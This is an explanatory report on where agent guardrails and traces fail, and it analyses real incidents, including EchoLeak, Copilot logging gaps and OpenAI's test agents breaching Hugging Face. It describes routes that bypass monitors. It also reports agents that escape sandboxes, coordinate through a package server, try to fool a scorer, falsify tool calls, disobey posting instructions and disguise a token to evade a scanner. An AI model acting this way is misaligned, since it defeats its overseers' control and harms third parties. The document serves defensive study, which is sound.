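Temporal rules are poor at detecting harm that lies in what the agent writes. On R-Judge, the five general rules of Kekatos and colleagues flagged 71 of 301 unsafe records (23.6%) and 44 of 270 safe ones (16.3%), so an alarm was weak evidence that a record was unsafe. Most of the unsafe records involved private details in a reply, false information or dangerous advice. A reply with bad medical advice can have the same tools, order and approvals in its trace as a helpful one.

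More specific rules can catch some violations that general rules miss. In one R-Judge record, an agent gave a dog walker permanent access to a smart lock without the owner's consent. The general rules missed this, but a rule requiring consent for permanent access caught it. For this to work, someone had to think of that rule, and the tool call had to state whether the access was permanent.

Suppose the support agent tells a customer that the refund period has ended when a week remains. The agent has read one permitted record and sent one permitted email to the right person. To find the mistake, a person or a judging model has to compare the email with the order date and the company's refund policy.

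## Which actions do guardrails and traces miss?

A guardrail can check only the actions that pass through its enforcement point, and a trace contains only the steps that software recorded. Suppose the support company gives its agent a tool for running scripts so that the agent can prepare the weekly summary for managers. When the agent writes and runs a script, the harness checks one tool call and records one span. If the script also copies the customer records to an outside server, the email guardrail never runs, because the agent sent no email. The trace shows that the script ran successfully and took four seconds, but not that it copied the records.

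### Where controls sit and what they can read

Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026), in *guardscope*, compare four positions for a control. Each gives access to different information.

| Position | What a control there can read | What it lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gateway in front of the tool servers | The full content and headers of tool calls routed through it | Anything that takes another route |
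| The harness's own permissions | The tool's name, its arguments and the session so far | What the tool's code does once it starts |
| Policy engine inside the program | The argument values at the moment of the call | What the tool's code does once it starts |
| Operating-system kernel | File paths, network addresses and which process started which | The tool, the session and the user's request |

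A program must send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or use the network. On Linux, a technology called eBPF lets an administrator attach small programs to hooks, which are points in the kernel where these requests pass. Some hooks only record a request, but *ContractWarden* (2026) explains that others can deny it before it takes effect.

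The row for policy engines describes the engine that Toyoda and colleagues tested. Some engines in the same position, such as Progent, also apply rules to tool names, so a company has to check what its own engine can read.

Even within one product, a control may cover fewer actions than its name suggests. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the documentation for its agent-building library, states that tool guardrails run only on function tools that the developer defines. They don't run on hosted tools or on the built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and editing files. OpenAI also warns that input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails only for the agent that writes the final answer. By default, an input guardrail runs at the same time as the agent, so the agent may already have called a tool by the time the guardrail detects a problem.

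In Claude Code, the operating system can confine the agent's shell commands to certain files and network addresses, but Anthropic notes that this sandbox doesn't cover the agent's file tools, local MCP servers or hooks (commands that the harness runs automatically at set moments). Denying the sandbox access to a password file therefore doesn't stop the file-reading tool from opening it, which takes a separate permission rule. The University of Vermont tells staff that a control on one path does not automatically cover the other. Anthropic's remedy is to run the whole program in a container or virtual machine. The sandbox is also off by default, and if it cannot start, Claude Code runs the commands without it unless an administrator has changed that setting.

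A filter on the model's own input and output covers even less. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* explains that such a filter cannot inspect the data that moves between an agent and its tools, and recommends extra checks there.

### Fifteen routes on paper

Toyoda and colleagues drew on real harnesses to list 15 routes from a model's decision to its effect. Several AI models proposed and reviewed candidate routes. The researchers then derived which routes each of eight designs would check. One design has no control, three use gateways, three place the control in the harness, and one uses the kernel. The table shows four of the eight.

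| Route of action | Plain gateway | Gateway with forced routing | Harness permissions | Kernel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool that changes only the harness's memory | No | No | Yes | No |
| File or network operation made directly by tool code | No | No | No | Yes |
| Program that a tool call starts and waits for | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Background process that outlives the call | No | No | No | Yes |
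| Direct network connection | No | Blocked | No | Yes |
| Connection through a helper on the same machine | No | No | No | Yes |
| Tool server reached over HTTP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Local tool server reached through pipes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Local tool server reached through another local channel | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool server called from inside another tool | Depends | Depends | No | Yes |
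| Delegation to another agent | Depends | Depends | Depends | Yes |
| Task handed to a scheduler or similar service | No | No | No | Depends |
| Effect produced from the model's text without a tool call | No | Depends | No | Yes |
| Protocol request other than a tool call | Depends | Depends | No | Yes |
| Request from a tool server back to the harness | No | No | No | Yes |

In theory, a plain gateway can check one route, the harness's permissions can check five, and a control in the kernel can check 13. Every design outside the kernel misses the same five routes: direct operations by tool code, background processes, local helpers, scheduled tasks and requests from tool servers. For example, the harness checks the command that starts a background process, but nothing checks what the process does after the call returns. Scheduled tasks are harder to monitor because a program outside the harness's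 process tree runs them, perhaps hours later.

The entry for direct operations by tool code is probably too pessimistic for some products. Toyoda and colleagues give Claude Code's file tools as an example of this route, but according to Anthropic's documentation, permission rules apply to those tools. The harness can therefore check a request to read a file before the tool opens it. This check doesn't cover anything the tool's code does beyond the request, such as opening a second file.

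Counting routes also says little about an agent that can't use most of them. If *R* is the set of routes available to an agent and *C* is the set that a control checks, then

coverage = |*R* ∩ *C*| / |*R*|

A support agent that can only call remote tools over HTTP has one way to act, and a plain gateway covers it. If the company adds a shell, the agent may also be able to start programs, leave them running, open connections, contact local helpers and schedule tasks. The gateway then covers one of six routes, the harness's permissions cover two, and a kernel control covers five, or all six if it has the right hooks for scheduled tasks. Often the easiest way to improve coverage is not to give the agent a shell.

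Adding a gateway to the harness's permissions leaves the derived count at five, because the plain gateway checks only tool calls over HTTP, which already pass through the harness. The company gains detail because it can compare the call the harness approved with the request that left the machine, but a background process still passes through neither control. Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining controls outside the kernel adds information but not coverage. This is correct for the five routes that escape all of these controls, but slightly too strong for the others. A gateway may check calls to a tool server from inside another tool, which the harness's permissions miss, and forced routing can block direct connections.

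### What the test runs measured

The derived table describes what a control in each position could check. To find out what real products check, Toyoda and colleagues built all eight designs and ran 15 scripted actions through each. The actions used only four of the 15 routes: tool calls over HTTP, local tool calls through pipes, direct operations by tool code, and direct network connections. They did not test the other 11 routes, which include every "depends" entry in the table.

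Software replayed the same actions in each run, without a language model. Before each run, the researchers checked that the control refused one action its policy forbade, so that they wouldn't mistake a control that hadn't started properly for one with poor coverage. A separate kernel sensor recorded what happened on the machine, and the researchers compared that record with the control's log.

Seven of the 15 actions were tool calls. The other eight wrote files, started processes, read credentials or opened connections directly.

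| Design tested | Tool calls checked | Direct actions checked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harness permissions with a gateway | 7 of 7 | 0 of 8 |
| Kernel control (ActPlane) | 0 of 7 | 7 of 8 |

ActPlane, an open-source system that enforces rules in the Linux kernel, allowed six of the 15 actions and denied one by ending the process. The other eight, which were the seven tool calls and one kind of network message, passed unchecked because its hooks did not cover them. A kernel control could in principle check those channels, so a company should ask which hooks a product has, not just whether it works in the kernel. Combined, the two designs in the table would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, although the researchers did not run them together. ActPlane also failed to load on two other Linux kernel versions they tried.

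The counts for the plain gateway were the same with a second harness, and those for most designs were the same on two types of processor, so the counts likely depend on where the control sits rather than on the particular machine. But "checked" means only that an action crossed an enforcement point. A gateway with a badly written policy can check every email and still approve one that contains 400 customers' records. Toyoda and colleagues did not measure how often the controls made the right decision.

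### Violations inside a script

A check on a script may also miss a harmful step. The harness can read the command that starts the script, but the step may be inside a file that the agent wrote earlier. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu et al., 2026) tested this with 38 rules from real software projects, such as running the tests before saving a change to the shared code. For each rule, a coding agent produced two runs that obeyed it and three that broke it. One violation used a direct tool call, another a script, and the third put the forbidden step in a helper file that looked harmless.

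ActPlane detected 77.2% of the 114 violations. Three tool-call-level checks, including a version of FIDES, detected between 34% and 40%, and almost none of the violations in helper files. ActPlane also wrongly intervened in 18 of the 76 obedient runs (24%), while the other checks did so in 24 to 28 runs. A second agent had translated the rules into ActPlane's format. After the researchers showed that agent the missed cases, it revised the rules once, and ActPlane's detection rate rose to 94.7%. The researchers tested the revised rules on those same cases, so the rate would probably be lower on new violations.

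This result is compatible with the guardscope runs because the two tests used different actions. Zheng and colleagues tested commands and file changes, which ActPlane has hooks for, but nearly half of the guardscope actions were tool calls, which it has no hooks for. Zheng's team also designed both ActPlane and the test they ran on it.

OpenAgentSafety, the workplace suite from which Zhang and colleagues took their test runs, has 361 tasks. The undefended agent behaved unsafely in 106 of them. ActPlane prevented 78 of these (74%) but also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. Some of the 28 misses were harmful messages or harmful text in a file, which ActPlane does not inspect. In others, the agent changed something inside a separate service, such as a database, and the kernel hooks did not record the change. Preventing that kind of harm requires a check in the service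 or in the protocol the agent uses to reach it.

ActPlane slowed replayed agent runs by 1.9% and a heavy compilation job by up to 8.4%. For most agents, writing good rules will therefore be a bigger problem than the delay.

### What kernel records lack

Kernel records cover many routes but contain little about an action's purpose. When the support agent reads the customer file to prepare a manager's summary, the kernel may record that a process opened that file. If the agent reads the same file because of a prompt injection, the record looks the same because it doesn't include the user's request, the tool's name or the text the agent read just before.

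*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a proposed specification for controls on agents, accepts kernel monitoring as a way to enforce fixed prohibitions, such as a ban on a particular file or network address. But a vendor cannot claim conformance with kernel monitoring alone, because a kernel monitor cannot determine whether an action fits what the user asked for.

Kernel records also include activity unrelated to the agent, because other programs on the machine open files and start processes too. According to Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents*, the security vendor Sysdig found about seven processes for every action in an agent's log. Sysdig sells a product that combines kernel records with agent logs, and the announcement gives no sample or counting method. The ratio also doesn't measure how many harmful actions the logs miss, because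 one ordinary command to build a program can start dozens of processes.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, so it can hide an agent entirely from a kernel monitor on the host. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes this problem with Cowork, the company's agent for office work. The virtual machine that contained the agent also kept customers' security software from inspecting what happened inside. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring. A company that wants kernel records from such an agent needs a sensor inside the virtual machine.

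### Matching kernel events to spans

A span records the tool and its arguments, and kernel events record the effects on the machine. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) matches them to produce a combined record without changing the agent's code. It reads the traffic between the agent and its model just before encryption or just after decryption, and uses eBPF to record processes, files and connections.

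AgentSight first discards events from processes that do not descend from the agent. It then links the remaining events to the model's responses in three ways. Process lineage connects a program to whatever started it, even through several generations. Timing connects an event to a model response that came before it within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds. Argument matching finds file names, addresses or commands from the response in the kernel events. A second language model then reads the combined record and judges whether the actions fit the agent's task.

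The same method works with ordinary spans. Suppose the support agent calls its script tool at 14:05:00 to prepare the weekly summary, and the call returns four seconds later.

| Kernel event | Link to the span | What the combined record shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14:05:00, the harness starts process 4102 | Lineage and time | This process is the script |
| 14:05:01, process 4102 opens the customer file | Lineage and time | Expected for a summary |
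| 14:05:03, process 4102 connects to an unknown address | Lineage and time, but the address is not in the call's arguments | A transfer that the task does not explain |
| 14:20:00, a child of process 4102 writes a file | Lineage only, since the span has ended | A background process outlived the call |

Neither record would have been enough here, because the span doesn't include the connection and the kernel events don't show that the script was supposed to produce a summary. Kernel events may also miss actions that spans record, such as a tool call that changes only the harness's memory.

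Each way of linking an action to an agent run can fail. If one harness handles two tickets at once, lineage identifies the harness but not the ticket, so it helps to run each ticket in its own process or container. A scheduled task is not a descendant of the agent and may run long after the time window, so it can only be matched by names and addresses. Operating systems also reuse process numbers, so a match by number can attach a new program's actions to an old run. *ContractWarden* describes kernel storage that ties information to the process itself instead of its number.

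In one test of AgentSight, a coding agent followed a prompt injection on a web page and sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the judging model concluded that the actions did not fit the task. This and a few other case studies show that the matching works, but they include no detection rate or false-alarm rate, so they don't show how often the judging model would be right about a company's ordinary traffic. AgentSight added an average of 2.9% to the running time of three coding tasks, each repeated three times.

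### Forcing network traffic through the gateway

A company can remove some routes instead of monitoring them. The simplest way is to use a firewall that refuses every outgoing connection except those from the gateway. The support agent's script can still try to contact an outside server, but the connection fails. In the guardscope runs, this stopped both direct network actions, as the kernel sensor confirmed. A stricter version also sends calls to local tool servers through the gateway, which in theory raises the number of routes the gateway checks from one to three.

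The firewall blocks harmless software updates as well as theft, so the company has to add a permitted path for each legitimate need. If the gateway fails, the agent loses access to every outside service. Forced routing also does not prevent harm on the machine itself, where the script could still delete the customer file or pass it to a scheduler.

How much a company learns about permitted traffic depends on the proxy. Anthropic says the built-in proxy for its shell sandbox allows or blocks requests by hostname and does not read encrypted traffic, so anyone who needs to inspect the content has to supply a different proxy. Anthropic's engineers now treat each permitted address as a "capability grant", because the agent can use every function offered by the service at that address.

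### A checklist for defenders

The 15 routes fall under a few questions about a particular agent. The remedies below combine the designs already described with ordinary security practice, and no study has measured them all together.

| Class of route | What to find out | What helps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effects inside tool code and scripts | Can the code open files or connections that the call does not mention? | Kernel monitoring, and a container around the whole harness |
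| Work that continues after the call | Can the agent leave processes running or schedule tasks? | Ending all its processes when the call returns, and blocking access to schedulers |
| Services on the same machine | Can the agent reach databases, helpers or local tool servers? | Separate credentials, and routing tool servers through the gateway |
| Direct network connections | Can anything except the gateway reach the outside? | A firewall that refuses other connections |
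| Other agents | Does an agent that receives delegated work have the same checks? | Shared settings, with a separate test for each agent |
| Messages that are not tool calls | Does any control examine other protocol requests, or text that the harness turns directly into file changes? | Disabling unused features and adding a check where the effect occurs |
| Tools that act only in memory | Does the harness check and record them? | A permission rule and a span for each call |

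A team can test each row by trying a harmless action that its policy forbids, such as writing an empty file to a restricted folder, while an independent kernel sensor runs. If the file appears and the control's log contains no decision about it, that route bypasses the control. The team should repeat the test after updates, because a new tool or plugin can open another route even if the guardrail hasn't changed.

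## What did guardrails and records do in real incidents?

Companies publish much more about attacks that got past their guardrails than about attacks they blocked, and intrusions that left no record and went unnoticed aren't reported at all. Public incidents can therefore show how controls fail, but not what share of attacks they detect.

The first three cases involve Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. Customers were already using it. In the later cases, AI companies were training or testing agents, or using them internally, sometimes with protections deliberately switched off.

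### EchoLeak: an email that passed two controls

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider could steal data from Copilot by sending an employee a single email. The employee didn't have to click on anything. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), the attacker could extract anything in Copilot's context, the text available to it while it prepares an answer.

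Microsoft already had guardrails against this kind of attack. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes a classifier that looks for prompt injections and a filter that redacts links, and the attack evaded both. Multiplying the miss rates of two controls, so that 10% each becomes 1% together, assumes that they fail independently. It underestimates the risk when an attacker can study both controls and design one email to pass them together.

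Microsoft finalised a patch in May, about four months after the report, and the flaw became public on 11 June. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) quotes Microsoft's advisory and gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Customers didn't have to do anything, and there was no evidence that anyone had used the flaw maliciously. That is less reassuring if a successful attack could have left no evidence, and at least one of Copilot's records was unreliable at about that time.

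### Files that Copilot opened without an audit entry

On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio noticed that Copilot sometimes opened a file without leaving an entry in the customer's audit log. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that the entry appeared when Copilot's answer linked to the file, but not when a user had asked for a summary without a link. The entry could also be missing by chance. Korman found the flaw while trying to produce log entries to test one of his company's products.

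The harm here was that Copilot's file access went unrecorded. No guardrail failed, since Copilot was opening files for a user who had asked it to. An employee about to join a competitor could have used Copilot to read company files without leaving a record for an investigator to find. A behavioural baseline built on the same log would also have missed this activity, however many files the employee read.

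Even when the log worked, it recorded the access as a Copilot interaction, not as an ordinary file access. Korman considers this correct because the employee didn't open the file directly. But an investigator who searches only for ordinary file accesses will miss what employees read through Copilot.

Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and completed a fix on 17 August, 44 days after Korman found it. It didn't assign a CVE number, the public identifier for a software vulnerability, and told Korman it had no plans to notify customers. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had found and reported the same problem a year earlier. heise's *AI assistant* gives a similar account of Korman's discovery and his dealings with Microsoft.

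The log was therefore probably unreliable during the months when EchoLeak worked. Microsoft may have had other records to check, so this doesn't contradict its statement about malicious use. But a customer who searched the audit log for suspicious file access and found nothing could not have relied on that result. Fixing the software doesn't restore the missing entries.

Soon afterwards, Datadog Security Labs found that Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, also had a logging gap. From at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, it didn't log certain changes to agents' sharing, authentication, logging and publication. Someone could therefore have changed an agent's logging without leaving a record. Microsoft fixed the problem by 5 October, but Datadog later found that two of the four kinds of event it had reported were again sometimes missing from the log.

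### Confidential emails that Copilot summarised

A company can label an email "Confidential" and set a rule that stops Copilot from processing it. In January 2026 this protection failed for emails in users' Drafts and Sent Items folders. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* quotes Microsoft's notice confirming that Copilot's chat was "incorrectly" processing emails with a confidential label. Computing's *Microsoft Copilot bug led to confidential emails being summarised* reports that Microsoft blamed an error in its own code.

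According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* (2026), customers had applied the labels and configured the rules correctly. An administrator who reviewed the settings would have found nothing wrong. Labels for permitted readers, such as those in FIDES, have the same weakness, because they can stop a transfer only if the software checks them every time.

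Users can normally read their own drafts and sent mail, so the summaries probably revealed little to anyone who wasn't already allowed to see it. The failure still mattered to companies that had forbidden Copilot to process legal or medical correspondence. Computing writes that the problem was first detected on 21 January, while TechRepublic writes that customers reported it that day. If TechRepublic is right, customers noticed the failure before Microsoft's own monitoring did. Microsoft began deploying a fix in early February, but by the middle of the month it hadn't finished or disclosed how many organisations the error affected.

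### OpenAI's test agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well two of its models could attack software. OpenAI's technical report attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a particular weakness in a program. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block such work in its products, because they would have hidden what the models could do. The agents also ran without the products' standing instructions or the model that reviews risky tool calls.

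OpenAI relied mainly on isolation instead. Each agent worked in a container with no direct access to the internet, but it could install software from an internal package server. Agents used this server first as a message board and then as a route to the internet. Many of them were looking for a way around tasks they couldn't complete. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

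Once online, the agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed and used them together with weaknesses in the company's systems. They ran code on 41 production workers, which process data sets, and took full control of at least one machine. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, adds that the only customer content the agents accessed was five data sets that seemed to be connected with security tests. The only customer records they read were operational data about search queries.

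### Three alerts before OpenAI understood

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents earlier. In late May, during training, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security monitor flagged a scan of the internal network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

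The guardrail worked, since a monitor detected the activity and people found the cause two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, but they misjudged its importance. OpenAI doesn't explain the decision, but a network scan may have seemed unremarkable in a test where agents are supposed to attack software. Snowflake's detector similarly made an allowance for authorised security testers.

On 4 July the agents sent the package server so much traffic that it stopped working. A second alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the server. The responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used. But the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. A rebuilt server came online early on 6 July, and cyber tests resumed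 the next day. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July.

The third alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, after agents had begun attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders began to stop the test runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's credential store and took control of the machine that ran the package server. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier signals as warnings that OpenAI missed or didn't act on. OpenAI acknowledges that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

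Hugging Face reacted faster. It uses a language model to sort through its security telemetry, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that correlating several of the resulting signals revealed the intrusion. The agents first extracted data from its servers early on 11 July, and Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible.

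The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI learned of its own role only on 20 July, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. Each company had part of the evidence, so they had to compare it to identify the source.

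### What the records allowed investigators to reconstruct

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, covering 9 to 13 July. According to its technical timeline, quoted on the link page skybrian, it reconstructed them from the agent's logs on a code sandbox. The agents had worked through short-lived environments and ordinary public websites, so records from Hugging Face's own servers alone would probably have shown less of their activity.

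Hugging Face used language models to reconstruct the timeline and identify stolen credentials because a person couldn't read that many actions quickly. According to Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers*, the work took hours instead of days. But the commercial models Hugging Face tried blocked the analysis because the attack data looked harmful, so it had to run GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. A company that plans to investigate incidents with a commercial model should check beforehand that the model will process attack logs.

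*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the incident from OpenAI's side. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. During six days at OpenAI, they analysed 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack.

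This case was hard to monitor because an ordinary trace covers only one run. On 10 July one agent found 14 working credentials and posted them on the board, where agents in other runs could use them. A temporal rule applied to a single run might detect that an agent had used an unfamiliar credential, but the trace showing how that credential was found would belong to another run. Wijk and colleagues had to match each message to the agents that wrote and read it. A live monitor would need to do the same matching while the agents worked.

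The transcripts also contained evidence of the agents' motives. OpenAI's report describes agents that tried to cheat by finding the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenTelemetry's default settings would have recorded none of this reasoning.

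But the transcripts lacked the time of each action, which every basic span includes. They gave only approximate start and end times for each run, and the investigators had to estimate the rest. To check for missing activity, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the action that had written each one. They estimate that they had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts lacked small pieces, partly because containers had reset. Comparing two separate records of the same activity is a good way to find gaps, and other companies could do it too.

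The agents had falsified tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts, although the falsified calls the investigators found were small, obvious tests. Around 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think that some outside process killed them, but could not identify it. The attack had therefore weakened before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents, and there is no good reason to credit a guardrail with weakening it.

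The investigators spent about $400,000 worth of computing credits on GPT-5.6 Sol, which read most of the material for them. It made errors that they didn't catch for some time, and because it was also one of the two models in the attack, they could not rule out that it had misled them. They had no access to the research model, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether its safeguards worked. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents.

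### Would the missing guardrails have helped?

OpenAI thinks guardrails would have helped. In preliminary experiments on runs from the incident, the reviewing model from its coding product flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. OpenAI also repeated the test with the product's harness and standing instructions, and found that models' tendency to compromise systems outside their task could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level. OpenAI doesn't report the number of runs or the false-alarm rate, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

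This attack may also be easier for a monitor to detect than its scale suggests, because the agents often wrote down exactly what they were doing. The attack would be harder to recognise from their actions alone. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously while it explored what it could do.

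OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions to training runs and tests. It claims that this monitoring would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but an earlier warning helps only if the people who receive it stop the agents, and the alert of 27 June didn't prevent the break-in even though it came two weeks before.

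A new rule for responders may therefore be more important than the monitor. OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers. This applies the fail-closed principle to human responders. How much legitimate work is interrupted will depend on how often false alarms take longer than 30 minutes to resolve.

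OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and staff then have another 30 minutes to decide. Even 30 minutes can be a long time. On 11 July, the agents posted credentials from Hugging Face's servers on the message board 26 minutes after first extracting data.

### OpenAI's paused internal deployment

On 20 July, OpenAI linked its test agents to Hugging Face and published its account of restoring a model built for long tasks, which it had paused after internal use. The incidents behind the pause were smaller, but they show why OpenAI began to monitor sequences of actions.

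In one incident, OpenAI told the model to post the results of a programming benchmark only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The benchmark's instructions were to post results on the public website GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

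In the other incident, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked its first attempt because it contained an access token, so the model disguised the token and the scanner no longer recognised it. The scanner had worked as designed, but the model learned from the block what to change. The model also explained what it was doing, in its reasoning and in comments to the user. A monitor that reads the whole run can use both the blocked attempt and that explanation.

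OpenAI recreated such situations to test its new monitor, and rated the actions the monitor missed as low severity. In one case, the model connected to other machines under its user's account without a good reason, and tried but failed to reach machines belonging to other employees. In another, it ran a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end, but the command timed out.

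Those ratings seem lenient. The command was harmless partly through luck, and exploring other machines resembles the network scan that on-call staff had thought too minor to stop on 27 June. A better severity measure would include what the action could have done if it had succeeded.

OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it had restored access. That report covered the monitored internal deployment but not the ExploitGym runs, which lacked the same monitoring. It is therefore weak evidence about how agents behave elsewhere in the company.

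### Dates and causes compared

Two other incidents in 2026 also took a long time to come to light. In June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, which was not discovered until August. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests, the earliest in April.

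| Case | Began | Noticed | Fixed or stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EchoLeak | Unknown | By January 2025, by outside researchers | May 2025 |
| Copilot's audit log | By about August 2024 | About August 2024 and on 4 July 2025, by outside researchers | 17 August 2025 |
| Copilot Studio's log | By 29 August 2025 | By 2 September 2025, by outside researchers | By 5 October 2025, then partly failed again |
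| Copilot and labelled emails | By 21 January 2026 | 21 January 2026, probably by customers | Fix began in early February 2026 |
| Agents misusing OpenAI's package server | By May 2026 | Late May by staff, 27 June by a monitor | 20 July 2026 |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | By 13 July by Hugging Face, 20 July by OpenAI | 13 July 2026 |
| Medicare files | June 2026 | August 2026 | – |
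| Anthropic's security tests | April 2026 | By 30 July 2026 | – |

Outsiders noticed the problem first in at least four of these eight cases, and probably in five. This is partly because a company that finds and fixes a flaw by itself may never mention it. Microsoft didn't intend to announce the gap in Copilot's audit log, so few customers would have heard of it without Korman's article.

The causes also differ, and so do the tests that could have exposed them.

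| What failed | Example | How to test for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No suitable guardrail in the path | ExploitGym agents ran without the products' safeguards | List the protections that are off in each environment, then try a harmless forbidden action there |
| A guardrail judged wrongly | EchoLeak passed a classifier and a link filter | Attack all the layers together, not one at a time |
| A guardrail didn't apply its own rule | Copilot summarised labelled emails | Put a labelled test email in every folder and ask for a summary |
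| The record was missing | Copilot's audit log | Open a known file in several ways and look for each entry |
| People had the record but didn't act in time | OpenAI's alert of 27 June | Run a drill and measure the time until somebody stops the agent |

These tests take little work compared with an investigation, and most need repeating after updates, as the second failure in Copilot Studio's log shows. The test for missing records is the most urgent because a company cannot recover an entry that its software never wrote, whereas a company that misjudges an alert can return to the evidence later, as OpenAI did.

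## What is exposed when the monitoring system is breached?

When the support company's guardrail blocked the email to the stranger, the 400 customer records stayed inside the company. But if the company had turned on optional content recording, the trace contains a second copy of all 400, because the harness recorded the result of the database search. Someone who breaks into the trace store can take that copy without writing a ticket or fooling the agent.

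A thief who breaches a trace store may find customer records, internal documents and email drafts in one place, because the store collects material from every system the agent can read. It often has looser access rules than the customer database, since engineers open it whenever a response is slow, and an outside vendor may run it.

Gateways attract attackers because they call model providers for many applications and so need a working key for each provider. Microsoft (2026) points out that gateways and similar AI infrastructure concentrate credentials, access to data and the ability to run code. The company has investigated attacks on three such systems, including a gateway built with the open-source program LiteLLM. The attackers wanted credentials, lasting access and computing power they could make money from.

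The damage depends on what the intruder reaches.

| What the intruder reaches | What the intruder can do | What the company can do afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stored data | Read prompts, documents and tool results from past runs | Warn the people concerned, since nobody can recall the copies |
| Keys | Use models, tools or cloud accounts in the company's name | Replace the keys and find out how the intruder used them |
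| The component that makes the decisions | Allow, block or change calls, and usually read the traffic and keys as well | Reinstall clean software, replace the keys and recheck the decisions made in the meantime |

### The Braintrust breach

Braintrust runs a platform for evaluating and observing AI systems, where customers can store their model providers' keys so that the platform can call models for them. On 4 May 2026, after a report of suspicious behaviour, Braintrust discovered that someone had gained access to one of its Amazon Web Services accounts. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*, the company locked the account, replaced its internal secrets and emailed customers the next day. In a notice quoted in Security Affairs' *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks*, it recommended that all customers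 replace, as a precaution, any organisation-wide provider keys they had used with Braintrust.

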